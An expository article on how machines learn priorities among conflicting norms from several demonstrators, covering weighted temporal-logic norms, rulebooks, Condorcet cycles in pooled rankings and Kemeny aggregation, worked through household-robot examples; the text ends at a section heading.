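# Cyclic Majority Priorities among Learned Norms: Causes, Rankings and Inconsistent Individuals

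## What it means for one norm to outrank another, and how a machine learns it

A norm is a rule of conduct that people expect an agent to follow, such as keeping rooms clean, not interrupting or not stealing. A household robot or a self-driving car has many norms and will eventually face a situation in which it cannot follow them all. It then needs priorities among them. Programmers can write these priorities by hand, or the machine can learn them from demonstrators, the people whose behaviour or stated choices serve as its data.

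When a machine learns from several demonstrators, each may rank the norms consistently while one majority puts norm A above B, another puts B above C, and a third puts C above A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. No ranking of the three norms agrees with all three majorities, so whoever builds the machine must pick a compromise ranking, decide at random, or leave the norms unranked. A single person's choices can also form a cycle, which may come from carelessness, a change of mind, or a way of weighing several considerations together. But "above" has to be defined first, and researchers have given it several different meanings.

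### Norms as formulas

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, write norms in linear temporal logic, a formal language that adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Their example is a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a human. The robot's cleaning duty uses the operator "always", with the symbol G:

G roomsClean

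The formula is true of a course of events if the rooms are clean now and at every later time step. A norm of courtesy, that the robot should not talk to people while they are speaking, also needs "until", with the symbol U (the sign ¬ means "not"):

for every human h: G (¬talk U ¬talking(h))

The part in brackets requires the robot to stay silent at every step until h stops speaking. If h is already silent, this part requires nothing. Two other norms in the example forbid damage to the robot and injury to humans.

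A formula of this kind is either true or false of a whole trajectory, the complete sequence of states and actions. One dirty floor at one moment makes "always clean" false for the whole trajectory, which is why conflicts are so common. Two norms conflict when the agent ought to do one thing, ought to do another, and cannot do both. In standard logics of obligation, a single conflict makes everything obligatory, a defect called normative explosion. A planner that tries to maximise the probability of keeping all norms cannot rank plans in a conflict, because that probability is zero for every plan. The vacuum robot faces this problem with the cleaning duty alone, because the human keeps making messes and the battery needs recharging.

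### Weights, levels and partial orders

Kasenberg and Scheutz's way out is to let the robot suspend a norm for some time steps and pay for each of them. The violation cost of a trajectory τ under norm i, Violᵢ(τ), is the smallest number of time steps that one must delete from τ so that what remains satisfies the norm. Later steps count for less: a deletion at step t costs γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below one. Each norm then gets a positive weight wᵢ, and the total is

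Viol(τ) = w₁·Viol₁(τ) + w₂·Viol₂(τ) + … + w_N·Viol_N(τ)

The robot follows the plan with the lowest expected total penalty. In the vacuum example the weights are 1 for cleaning, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for avoiding damage and 40,000 for preventing injury, with γ = 0.99. If a puddle would damage the robot but evaporates in three steps, waiting has a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701 and vacuuming has a penalty of 200, so the robot waits. If there is broken glass instead, and the human walks into the room with probability 0.125 per step, leaving the glass for one step has an expected penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, so the robot vacuums it up for a penalty of 200. When the robot can warn the human, who may be on the phone, the plan with the lowest expected penalty is to risk the interruption and then leave the glass there forever, for a total of 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) =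 103.96.

When norms are only weighted, enough of one can always outweigh another. By the same arithmetic, if the human had less than about a one-in-40,000 chance per step of walking into the glass, leaving it there unannounced would count as less bad than the damage to the robot. Some designers will find that sensible, but others will want a norm against injury that no amount of convenience can outweigh. A later paper, *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), provides this by giving every rule a whole-number priority as well as a weight. The agent trades off rules of equal priority by weight, but no amount of satisfaction at a lower level justifies a violation at a higher one. In the paper's example, a robot shops for a person who wants a pair of glasses and a watch, and it can afford only one of them. Its rule against leaving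 with unpaid goods has priority 1 and its rule to bring everything home has priority 0, so it buys the glasses and leaves the watch, whatever the weights. The drawback of strict levels is that the agent must accept any loss at a lower level to avoid even a trivial violation at a higher one.

Both schemes require the designer to specify how every pair of norms compares. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) dropped that requirement for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. They define a rule as any function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, such as the time a car spends above the speed limit. A rulebook is a finite set of rules with a preorder, which is a priority relation that is transitive (if A is over B and B over C, then A is over C) but need not be complete. Two rules may have the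 same rank, or they may be incomparable, which means that nobody has decided how they compare.

The order on rules then induces a separate order on outcomes. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher rule that x breaks less badly. When every rule is ranked above or below every other, we compare the outcomes on the top rule and move down only to settle ties. Otherwise, some outcomes stay incomparable. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that meets an obstacle and can either squeeze past within its lane or swing out over the lane boundary. If lane-keeping and clearance are unranked, the rulebook does not rank these manoeuvres either. Squeezing past is better if a designer puts lane-keeping above clearance, and worse if the designer puts clearance first.

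### Learning the weights from behaviour

In all of these systems, somebody has to supply the priorities. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) instead takes a list of candidate norms and a set of recorded trajectories, and finds the weights that best explain what the demonstrator did. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, since multiplying them all by a constant would not change anyone's behaviour. It remains a good method to study because every step is explicit.

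The algorithm begins by turning the recordings into an observed policy. A "state" here includes the physical situation and a record of where each norm stands, given what has happened so far. In each state, the algorithm gives equal probability to every action the demonstrator took there at least once, on the assumption that she acts optimally by her own norms and so whatever she did must have been permissible. If she took two different actions in a state, each gets one half, however often she took either. In states she never visited, every action gets the same probability.

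Next comes a policy for an imaginary agent with weights w. In state s it takes action a with probability

exp(−β·Viol(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β·Viol(s, a′))

where Viol(s, a) is the expected weighted violation cost of taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. This is a Boltzmann policy. It favours cheap actions, the more sharply the larger β is. Kasenberg and Scheutz use it in place of the strictly optimal policy because it changes smoothly with the violation costs and never gives an action probability zero, which the following step requires.

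That step uses relative entropy to measure how far apart the two policies are. For distributions P and Q, relative entropy is the sum over x of P(x)·log(P(x)/Q(x)), and it is zero only if P and Q are identical. The algorithm computes it at each state and sums it, with the usual discount, along the paths the observed policy generates.

The last step adjusts the weights to make this total smaller. At each state, the gradient for norm i is approximately β times the difference between the violation of norm i expected from the observed actions and the violation expected from the Boltzmann policy. If the demonstrator breaks norm i more than an agent with the current weights would, the difference is positive and the weight of norm i falls; if she breaks it less, the weight rises. The formula is approximate because it ignores how the optimal plan shifts when the weights change. After each step, the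 algorithm projects the weights back so that they are non-negative and sum to one, and it repeats until they settle.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a three-by-three grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner. One norm, with weight w₁, is to always be in the "good" top-left cell. The other, with weight w₂, is to never be in the "bad" cell, which lies directly between the start and the good cell. Moves succeed 80% of the time and otherwise go in one of the other directions. The ratio of the weights determines which of four patterns of behaviour is optimal. For each pattern, the algorithm received ten episodes of ten time steps. Its candidate norms also included two decoys, the negations of the real norms.

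| Demonstrated behaviour | Ratio w₂/w₁ | True weights (w₁, w₂) | Recovered weights (w₁, w₂, decoys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up through the bad cell | below 1.82 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.668, 0.332, 0, 0 |
| Through the centre cell | 1.82 to 9.5 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0 |
| Along the right-hand side | 9.5 to 14 | 0.08, 0.92 | 0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019 |
| Avoids the bad cell, ignores the good one | above 14 | 0.06, 0.94 | 0, 0.934, 0.066, 0 |

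In the first three cases, the recovered weights reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, the resulting policy was wrong in some states, which Kasenberg and Scheutz attribute to their choice of β. The algorithm did not recover the exact weights in any of the cases, and they did not expect it to, since it infers the weights from behaviour alone.

In the top row, the demonstrator gave her two norms equal weight, but the algorithm gave the good-cell norm twice the weight of the other. She would have walked the same way if her true weights had been 0.4 for the good-cell norm and 0.6 for the bad-cell norm, which would have made the bad-cell norm the weightier one. The demonstrations determine only a range of ratios between the weights, and that range can include ratios that favor either norm, so the learned weights may not reveal her priorities. More varied demonstrations narrow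 the range. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of norms, and Kasenberg and Scheutz call it impractical for real systems.

### What happens when demonstrators are pooled

The 2018 algorithm assumes a single demonstrator and treats any action seen at least once as permissible. That rule is defensible for one consistent person, but it becomes a serious defect if one pools several people's recordings. Suppose that seven demonstrators meet the same conflict, in which one action keeps norm A and the other keeps norm B. The observed policy gives each action probability one half whether the group splits six to one or four to three in favour of A. The margin (the number who put A above B, minus the number who put B above A) is five in the first case and one in the second, yet in both the algorithm adjusts the weights towards making the two actions equally costly,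 as though the group were indifferent. It does the same for a majority of any size if there is even one dissenter.

The obvious fix is to use the actual frequencies, so that the weights reflect the size of the majority. For two actions, the Boltzmann policy matches a six-to-one split when their costs differ by ln(6)/β, and a four-to-three split when they differ by ln(4/3)/β, which is about six times smaller.

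A later paper, *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024), simulates agents that watch a whole population and, after every action they see, update the probability that a given norm is in force. However, the agents assume from the start that everyone follows one shared set of norms, apart from a small rate of violations, so they would treat a minority with different priorities as people who sometimes break the norms. They also learn only which norms exist, not how those norms rank, and an agent with several pending duties carries them out in the order they arose.

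### What later methods changed

Much of the later work keeps a numerical penalty for each norm and looks for better ways to set it. *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) bases the penalties on the order in which constraints are learned. Its system alternates between two steps. A neural network learns by trial and error to reach its goals in a traffic simulation, and a logic-based learner compares the resulting behaviour with that of experts and induces readable constraints, such as "do not leave the road". Each constraint becomes a penalty in the network's reward, and newer constraints carry larger penalties, as the companion paper *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) explains. When experts on a larger map steer round a pothole, the system learns a constraint against driving into it. That constraint outweighs the older one about staying on the road,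 so the car leaves the road, passes the hole and returns.

This handles exceptions well, because people tend to learn a general rule before its exceptions. It is more doubtful as a way of combining the views of several people. Ranking norms by when they were learned always gives an order without cycles, but if two groups of experts disagree about which of two norms matters more, whichever group's constraint the system learned last will prevail, so the same data in a different order could give a different answer.

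Another family of methods uses restraining bolts, which attach a numerical punishment to a temporal-logic description of each violation. Designers used to tune the punishments by trial and error, which made it hard to enforce a hierarchy of norms. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and uses an algorithm to compute the weights from a given order of priority, with formal guarantees on minimising violations. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler have extended restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, where the environments are much larger. The ranking is an input here, so someone has to decide whose ranking to use before applying the method.

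Other researchers learn from explicit comparisons. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, place the weights inside the temporal-logic formula, on its sub-formulas and on individual moments in time. People say which of two trajectories they prefer, and the algorithm searches for the weights that order as many of these pairs as possible correctly. The weights affect a trajectory's score but not whether it satisfies the formula, so an unsafe trajectory cannot outscore a safe one even if users prefer it. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, also let people answer that two courses of events are equally good or that they are incomparable. In their example, the supervisor of a robot bee most wants it to pollinate the tulips first and then another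 flower, but has no view on whether pollinating only tulips is better than pollinating two other kinds. The algorithm returns a preorder, as in a rulebook, but of goals instead of rules.

### Where a circle can appear

None of these representations can contain a cycle. A weight vector gives each norm one number, and if w_A is larger than w_B and w_B is larger than w_C, then w_A is larger than w_C. Outcomes can't form a cycle either, because each has a single total violation cost. Strict levels compare such totals level by level from the top, which also ranks outcomes in a single order. A rulebook may leave some pairs of norms unranked, but its priority relation is transitive by definition, so a designer who enters A over B, B over C and C over A has declared all three equal in rank.

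These methods therefore cannot preserve every comparison in cyclic data. If people prefer trajectory x to y, y to z and z to x, Karagulle and colleagues' algorithm can get at most two of the three comparisons right, and the weights it outputs do not reveal the cycle. Rahmani and Fu assume that their sample comes from a transitive preference, and they fill in missing comparisons by transitivity. If the preferences were cyclic, this step would rank every item in the cycle strictly above itself.

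If we record only which norm the demonstrator kept in each pairwise conflict, the recorded priorities can form a cycle, even when a single weight vector lies behind all her choices. Suppose norms A, B and C have weights 4, 3 and 2. If she must break either A or B for one time step, she breaks B and keeps A. If she must break either B or C for one step, she breaks C and keeps B. But if she must break either A for one step or C for three, the penalty is 4 for A and 6 for C (ignoring the discount), so she breaks A and keeps C. The record then ranks A over B, B over C and C over A, although her values contain no cycle.

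The record mistakenly treats a preference between outcomes as a priority between norms. A preference between outcomes also depends on how severely each norm is broken. The 2018 definition measures severity by how long a norm is broken, an assumption that Kasenberg and Scheutz say is probably false of real moral norms. In a rulebook, severity could instead be the speed of a car or the energy of a collision. Severity also affects the outcome in their grid, where there is no cycle. An agent whose bad-cell norm has one and a half times the weight of the other still walks through the bad cell, because the detour would keep it away from the good cell for longer. A pairwise priority only makes sense when severity is held fixed, for example by comparing one step of dirt with one step of interruption. Anyone who finds a cycle in learned priorities should first check that the conflicts behind it were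 comparable in this way.

A pair-by-pair record of one person's choices can be circular because of how that person chooses. More surprisingly, the majority preferences of several people can be circular even when no individual's ranking is. Suppose a designer learns a separate set of weights for each demonstrator, reads off each one's ranking at a fixed severity, and counts, for each pair of norms, how many people rank one above the other. This method keeps the margins that pooling the recordings discards, but it can still produce circular majorities.

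## How consistent people produce a cyclic majority

Suppose three people share a flat with a cleaning robot, and a designer has learned how each of them ranks three norms. Norm P is to stay out of occupied rooms, norm N is to make no noise at night, and norm F is to finish the cleaning on time. From most to least important, the rankings are:

- first person: P, N, F
- second person: N, F, P
- third person: F, P, N

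The first and third people put P above N, the first and second put N above F, and the second and third put F above P. Each majority is two to one, and together they form a cycle.

Suppose the hall needs vacuuming and people are in it all day. The robot can go in anyway (breaking P), come back at night (breaking N), or leave the hall until tomorrow (breaking F). Two of the three residents prefer that it come at night rather than go in now, two prefer that it wait until tomorrow rather than come at night, and two prefer that it go in now rather than wait. Whatever the robot does, a majority would have preferred another option.

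Each person here is consistent, but the three majorities are three different pairs of people. Each person belongs to two of these majorities and disagrees with the third. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Zwicker (2018), in *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, attributes Arrow's impossibility theorem to such cycles. Under that theorem, no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while respecting unanimity, judging each pair on its own and giving no one person control.

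A profile is the list of everyone's rankings. The majority relation is the set of pairwise priorities that more than half of the people hold. Each of these priorities has a margin, which is the number of people who hold it minus the number who hold the opposite. If the number of people is odd and nobody ranks two norms equally, no pair can tie. The majority relation is then a tournament, a graph with exactly one arrow between every two norms, pointing from the winner to the loser. A Condorcet cycle is a closed path along these arrows.

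### Seven demonstrators and four norms

The next example adds a fourth norm, C, which is to make no noise during calls, and seven demonstrators rank all four. This profile is small enough to work through by hand under any method for dealing with cycles.

| Demonstrators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | P, N, C, F |
| 2 | N, C, F, P |
| 3 | F, P, N, C |

Counting each pair gives six majorities:

| Majority priority | For | Against | Margin |
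|---|---|---|---|
| P over N | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| P over C | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| N over C | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| N over F | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C over F | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| F over P | 5 | 2 | 3 |

There are two cycles of three norms. In the first, P beats N, N beats F, and F beats P, which is the same cycle as in the flat, but with more people. In the second, P beats C, C beats F, and F beats P, because everyone ranks C directly below N and so C has the same wins and losses as N against the other two norms. A longer cycle runs through all four norms, from P to N to C to F and back to P. The three rankings all follow this cycle and differ only in where they start.

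No option in the profile beats every other by majority, so there is no Condorcet winner. F beats P, P beats both N and C, and N and C both beat F. Everyone ranks N above C, but they don't all agree on any other pair.

### Which cycles can occur

David McGarvey proved in 1953 that, with enough people, any set of arrows between options can be the majority relation, as long as each pair has at most one arrow. His construction uses two people for each arrow. For an arrow from A to B, one person ranks A first, B second and the remaining options in any order. The other ranks the remaining options first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both rank A above B but disagree on every other pair, so together they raise A's margin over B by two and leave all other margins unchanged.

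For four norms this takes at most twelve people, and usually far fewer are enough. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting with a Constant Number of Voters*, found that the smallest tournament that three people cannot produce has eight options. Three demonstrators with consistent rankings can therefore produce any tournament on seven or fewer norms, however cyclic. Two demonstrators can never produce a cycle, because a majority of two requires both to agree.

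Bernard Debord extended the result in 1987 from the direction of the majorities to their size. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) gives a version in which any set of margins is possible as long as they are all even or all odd, and they must be even if some pair ties. This restriction is unavoidable because the margin on each pair is the number of voters minus twice the number of dissenters. With seven voters, for example, every margin is odd.

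*Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) explains that for odd margins, one can start with a single arbitrary ranking, which makes every margin one in some direction, and then add McGarvey's pairs. If we start from P, N, C, F, the six margins above require one pair of people for P over N, one for P over C, three for N over C and two for F over P. The resulting group has fifteen people and the same margins as our seven. Margins therefore do not determine the profile, and a method that uses only margins must give both groups the same answer.

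### What rules a cycle out

These theorems let the number of people grow as large as necessary. For a fixed number of people, the strength of a cycle is limited. In a cycle of three norms, majorities put A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single ranking can contain at most two of these priorities, because all three together would be circular. Among n people, the three majorities therefore have at most 2n supporters in total, counting a person once for each majority she belongs to. If more than two thirds of the people supported each priority, the total would exceed 3 × (2/3)n = 2n, so no such cycle exists.

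The same condition also excludes longer cycles. Suppose every pair has a majority of more than two thirds and the shortest cycle has four or more norms. If the third norm in that cycle beats the first, the first three norms form a cycle. If the first beats the third, we can skip the second and get a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest, so a cycle of any length implies a cycle of three.

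Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, states the condition in whole numbers. If there are q rankings and every majority has at least s supporters, the majority relation is transitive when 3s > 2q. With seven demonstrators, the condition requires every majority to have at least five supporters. Four of our six majorities do, but N over F and C over F have only four each.

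The count also limits the margins. Since a margin is twice the number of supporters minus n, the three margins in a cycle can sum to at most n. In our example, the margins of 3, 1 and 3 sum to seven because every demonstrator holds two of the three priorities in each cycle. Any cycle among seven people must include a four-to-three vote, since three margins of at least three would sum to nine or more. One person can therefore break a cycle in such a small group by changing her ranking. If one of the two people who rank P, N, C, F switched to P, F, N, C, then F would beat both N and C by four to three, and the majorities would agree on the ranking F, P, N, C.

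Duncan Black's 1948 condition concerns the shape of people's rankings, not the size of majorities. Suppose the norms lie along a line, perhaps from those that protect the residents' peace to those that get the housework done. Each person has a favourite position on the line and ranks norms lower the further they lie from it on either side. Such rankings are single-peaked, so nobody ranks the middle one of any three norms last.

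Majorities cannot form a cycle if the three norms can be arranged on a line so that nobody ranks the middle one last. Suppose B is the middle norm, and majorities put A above B, B above C and C above A. Everyone who puts A above B must then rank C last, so the same majority also puts A above C, which contradicts the majority for C above A. The same argument rules out the reverse cycle. In our example, P, N and F cannot be arranged this way because the first group ranks F last, the second ranks P last and the third ranks N last.

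Strict single-peakedness is rare in a large group, because almost every possible ranking is held by someone. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) attributes the lack of cycles in elections to approximate single-peakedness, in which relatively few people rank the middle option last. In the 2017 Dutch election, for example, fewer than 20% of survey respondents ranked the centrist party D66 last among the three closest rivals, and about 80% had single-peaked rankings of the three.

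### How cyclic a profile is

A list of cycles does not show whether a circular tendency is strong or slight. Zwicker describes a method for splitting any set of margins into an acyclic part and a cyclic part. H. P. Young first applied this method to voting in 1974.

First, give each norm a score by adding up its margins against all the others, with defeats counted as negative. This is the symmetric Borda score, a version of the familiar voting method that awards points by rank. In our example the scores are:

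- P: 3 + 3 − 3 = 3
- N: −3 + 7 + 1 = 5
- C: −3 − 7 + 1 = −9
- F: 3 − 1 − 1 = 1

The acyclic part of the margin of A over B is A's score minus B's score, divided by the number of norms. For P over N, this is (3 − 5)/4 = −0.5. The cyclic part is the rest of the margin, which for P over N is 3 − (−0.5) = 3.5.

| Priority | Margin | Acyclic part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| P over N | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
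| P over C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| N over C | 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| N over F | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C over F | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| F over P | 3 | −0.5 | 3.5 |

The cyclic part is a single ring, P to N to C to F and back to P, with strength 3.5 on every arrow. The acyclic part alone would rank the norms N, P, F, C.

The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their pair-by-pair products add up to zero. Their sums of squares therefore add up to the sum of squares of the margins, as in Pythagoras's theorem. Here that total is 78, of which 29 is acyclic and 49 is cyclic, so we could call the profile 63% cyclic. For the three people in the flat the figure is 100%, because all three norms have a score of zero.

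This percentage needs a baseline, however, because it is above zero even for a group in complete agreement. If all seven demonstrators ranked the norms P, N, C, F, the cyclic share would be one sixth. The split counts margins as purely acyclic only if they add up, so that the margin of P over C equals the margin of P over N plus that of N over C. In a unanimous group every margin is seven, but the margin of P over C would have to be fourteen to meet this condition. Zwicker calls the cyclic part of a transitive majority relation a "hidden" cycle, and in this case it reflects no disagreement. The share is more useful for comparing profiles with the same number of norms than for testing whether a cycle exists.

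### How often cycles occur

The usual theoretical benchmark is the impartial culture, in which each person independently draws a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely. With three people and three norms there are 6³ = 216 combinations, and twelve of them are cyclic, which is 5.6%. With seven people the probability rises to 7.5%. In very large groups it approaches

1/4 − (3/2π)·arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%

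The 1/4 is the probability of a circle if the three majorities were independent coin tosses, since two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. The subtracted term is there because individuals are consistent. Anyone who holds two of the priorities in a circle must reject the third, which makes the majorities less likely to form a circle.

The more options there are, the more likely it is that none of them is a Condorcet winner. In a large random group, the probability of this is about 18% with four options, 25% with five and 49% with ten. These figures are for odd numbers of people. With an even number, a Condorcet winner is noticeably less likely, as *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) shows, but the probability approaches the same limit as the group grows.

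Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, consider people who rank a language model's possible responses, which can be very numerous. A reward model, which gives each response a single score, can represent the majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more people, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as responses are added. Their proof covers the impartial culture and a more general model in which some responses are more popular than others. The theorem concerns random rankings, not people's measured preferences.

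Real elections look very different. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots. Barbaro and Kurella did the same for surveys from 59 countries, reconstructing respondents' rankings from their ratings of parties or candidates.

| Collection | Cases | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Online polls (Todd and Volić) | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |
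| US ranked-choice elections (Todd and Volić) | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections (Todd and Volić) | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian elections (Todd and Volić) | 328 | 0 |
| National election surveys (Barbaro and Kurella) | 253 | 1 |

The only case among the national surveys is Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappears when respondents are weighted to match the electorate. A Condorcet winner can coexist with a cycle among lower-ranked options, so Barbaro and Kurella also checked every set of three parties or candidates. Five of the 8,099 sets were cyclic.

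The two American cycles were also weak. In a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, the cycle's three margins were 225, 73 and 15 votes. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, they were 557, 299 and 46 votes.

The online polls are the outlier, and they most resemble a group of demonstrators. Those with a Condorcet winner had on average 33 ballots and nine options, whereas the American elections averaged about 70,000 voters. Some of the 26% must be ties, which are common with so few ballots, rather than cycles. But when Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, looked for cycles alone in an earlier set of 10,354 polls, he found them in 17% of polls with at least ten votes and in only 2.1% of those with at least a hundred.

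Other kinds of ranking vary widely in how often they have a Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports one in 86% of all the cases in its collection, but in only 37% of the rankings of cities. A further 28% of the city rankings have an option that ties with some rivals and loses to none, which leaves about a third with neither. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) concluded that the practical importance of the paradox was unsettled. The later surveys have largely settled the question for national elections, but not for small groups or other subjects.

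None of these collections is about norms, and the random-ranking figures may be too high or too low for norms. The impartial culture assumes that the population is evenly split on every pair. If opinion leans even slightly, a large enough sample will almost always have the same majorities as the population, so as the sample grows, the probability of a cycle approaches zero if those majorities are transitive and one if they are circular. Tsetlin and colleagues proved that for three options and large samples, cycles are most likely under the impartial culture, unless the population's own majorities form a cycle. People surely do not rank norms at random. Nearly everyone will put preventing injury above a tidy floor, and a norm that everybody puts first cannot be part of a cycle.

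There is also a reason, though weaker than it looks, to expect more cycles among norms than among parties. A left-right scale organises much of people's political preferences, while privacy, quiet and punctuality don't obviously lie on any line. But Barbaro and Kurella found that about half of their elections needed three underlying dimensions to describe voters' ratings, and these elections had almost no cycles either.

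More importantly, an election needs only a winner, whereas a robot may need the order of every pair of norms. Ten norms contain 120 sets of three. In a large group, an average of between ten and eleven of these sets would be cyclic at the impartial-culture rate, and 0.07 at the rate in the national surveys. A designer with a handful of demonstrators should expect a number between these figures, but has little evidence about where it would fall.

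### Cycles that come from how the data were collected

This assumes that each demonstrator has one ranking and that every pairwise count includes everyone. Data on norm priorities often fail one of these conditions, which can produce a cycle that no majority holds.

Suppose all seven demonstrators agree, but their priorities depend on the day. On weekdays they rank the norms F, P, N, and at weekends P, N, F. If the designer asks about F and P on a Tuesday, and about N and F on a Saturday, the record will show F over P, N over F and, on any day, P over N. Each majority is seven to nothing, so the margins sum to 21. Seven fixed rankings can produce a cycle whose margins sum to at most seven, so they could not have produced this one. The cycle disappears when the two contexts are analysed separately. A weaker effect of context could keep the sum within the limit and go unnoticed.

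Asking different people about different pairs can also produce a cycle. In another household, four people rank the norms P, N, F and three rank them F, P, N. If everyone votes on every pair, there is no cycle, because P beats N by seven to nothing and both P and N beat F by four to three. But if only the last three people ever face a conflict between F and P, the recorded majority favors F over P, which completes a cycle. When the number of voters differs from pair to pair, the test uses shares instead of margins. In a true cycle, the three majorities can sum to at most 200% of the people, but here they sum to 100% + 57% + 100% = 257%.

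This second problem is hard to avoid when a machine learns from behaviour, because people reveal their priorities only in the conflicts they happen to meet. Somebody who works nights may never have to choose between a quiet night and a clean floor. Learning a separate set of weights for each demonstrator gives every person a complete ranking, but the algorithm fills some gaps with priorities the person never showed. Barbaro and Kurella had a similar problem when respondents had not rated a party. They put that party last, then repeated the analysis with the median rating instead, and found about as few cycles. However, they had around 1,700 respondents per election. With seven demonstrators, a single filled-in answer can reverse a four-to-three majority and so create or remove a cycle.

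## Kemeny rankings: contradicting the fewest individual judgments

If a cycle remains after the designer has checked the data, a machine that needs a ranking of its norms has to overrule at least one demonstrator. Each demonstrator's ranking amounts to a list of judgments about pairs of norms. The Kemeny ranking, which the mathematician John Kemeny proposed in 1959, contradicts the fewest of these judgments, counted over all the demonstrators.

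The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in opposite order. Four norms form six pairs, so the distance ranges from zero for identical rankings to six for a ranking and its reverse. A Kemeny ranking has the smallest total distance to the demonstrators' rankings.

### Two forms of the same rule

The running example has four norms: P (occupied rooms), N (noise at night), C (noise during calls) and F (finishing on time). The seven demonstrators' rankings head the columns below, where PNCF means P first, then N, C and F. Of the 24 possible rankings, the table shows the best one for each choice of top norm.

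| Ranking | Distance to PNCF (2 people) | Distance to NCFP (2 people) | Distance to FPNC (3 people) | Total distance | Margins overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPNC | 3 | 4 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| PNCF | 0 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 3 |
| NFPC | 3 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| CFPN | 4 | 3 | 3 | 23 | 11 |

FPNC is therefore the Kemeny ranking, with PNCF one contradiction behind.

The last column gives the second form of the rule, which Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, sets beside the first. Consider F and P. Five people put F above P and two put P above F, so any ranking contradicts at least two people on this pair. A ranking that puts P above F contradicts five. Overruling the majority adds three contradictions, which is exactly the margin. Adding this up over all pairs gives

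total distance = (sum of the minority votes on every pair) + (sum of the margins overruled)

The number of minority votes depends only on the demonstrators, not on the ranking we are testing. Here it is 2 + 2 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12. FPNC overrules the majorities for N over F and C over F, each with a margin of one, so its total is 12 + 2 = 14. PNCF overrules only the majority for F over P, with a margin of three, so its total is 12 + 3 = 15. Since the two forms differ by a constant, the ranking that minimises one also minimises the other.

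The second form depends only on the margins, so the group of fifteen people from McGarvey's construction has the same Kemeny ranking, although the total distance for this group is 38.

### Why F comes first although N and C each beat it

Four of the seven demonstrators put N above F, and the same four put C above F, so it looks odd that F ends up above both.

This is because the priority of F over P belongs to both three-norm cycles, the one through N and the one through C. Any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle. Overruling F over P breaks both cycles but adds three contradicted judgments. If the ranking keeps F over P, it adds the fewest by overruling N over F and C over F, which add one each. No ranking can add fewer than two, and only FPNC adds exactly two. F ranks first because it clearly beats P, which clearly beats N and C.

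A robot with this ranking will vacuum the hall at night if the only alternative is to leave it until tomorrow, even though four of its seven demonstrators would rather it waited. The Kemeny rule still selects this ranking over PNCF because PNCF would overrule five people on whether punctuality outranks staying out of occupied rooms.

The damage stays within the cycle, however. Davenport and Kalagnanam, in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, use the extended Condorcet criterion: if the items fall into two groups and every item in the first beats every item in the second by majority, every Kemeny ranking puts the first group above the second. If we added a norm against injuring people that most demonstrators put above each of the other four, it would take first place, and the order of the rest would not change.

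The Kemeny rule also never reverses a unanimous priority, such as N over C here, if the machine can represent every ranking. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) studies machines that cannot, because they score each item by a weighted sum of its features. The paper's "linear Kemeny rule" picks the weights whose ranking contradicts the fewest judgments, and it can rank one item above another that everybody prefers. A designer who wants norm priorities to follow from a few features, such as how much harm a violation does, should check the unanimous pairs separately.

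### The argument from axioms

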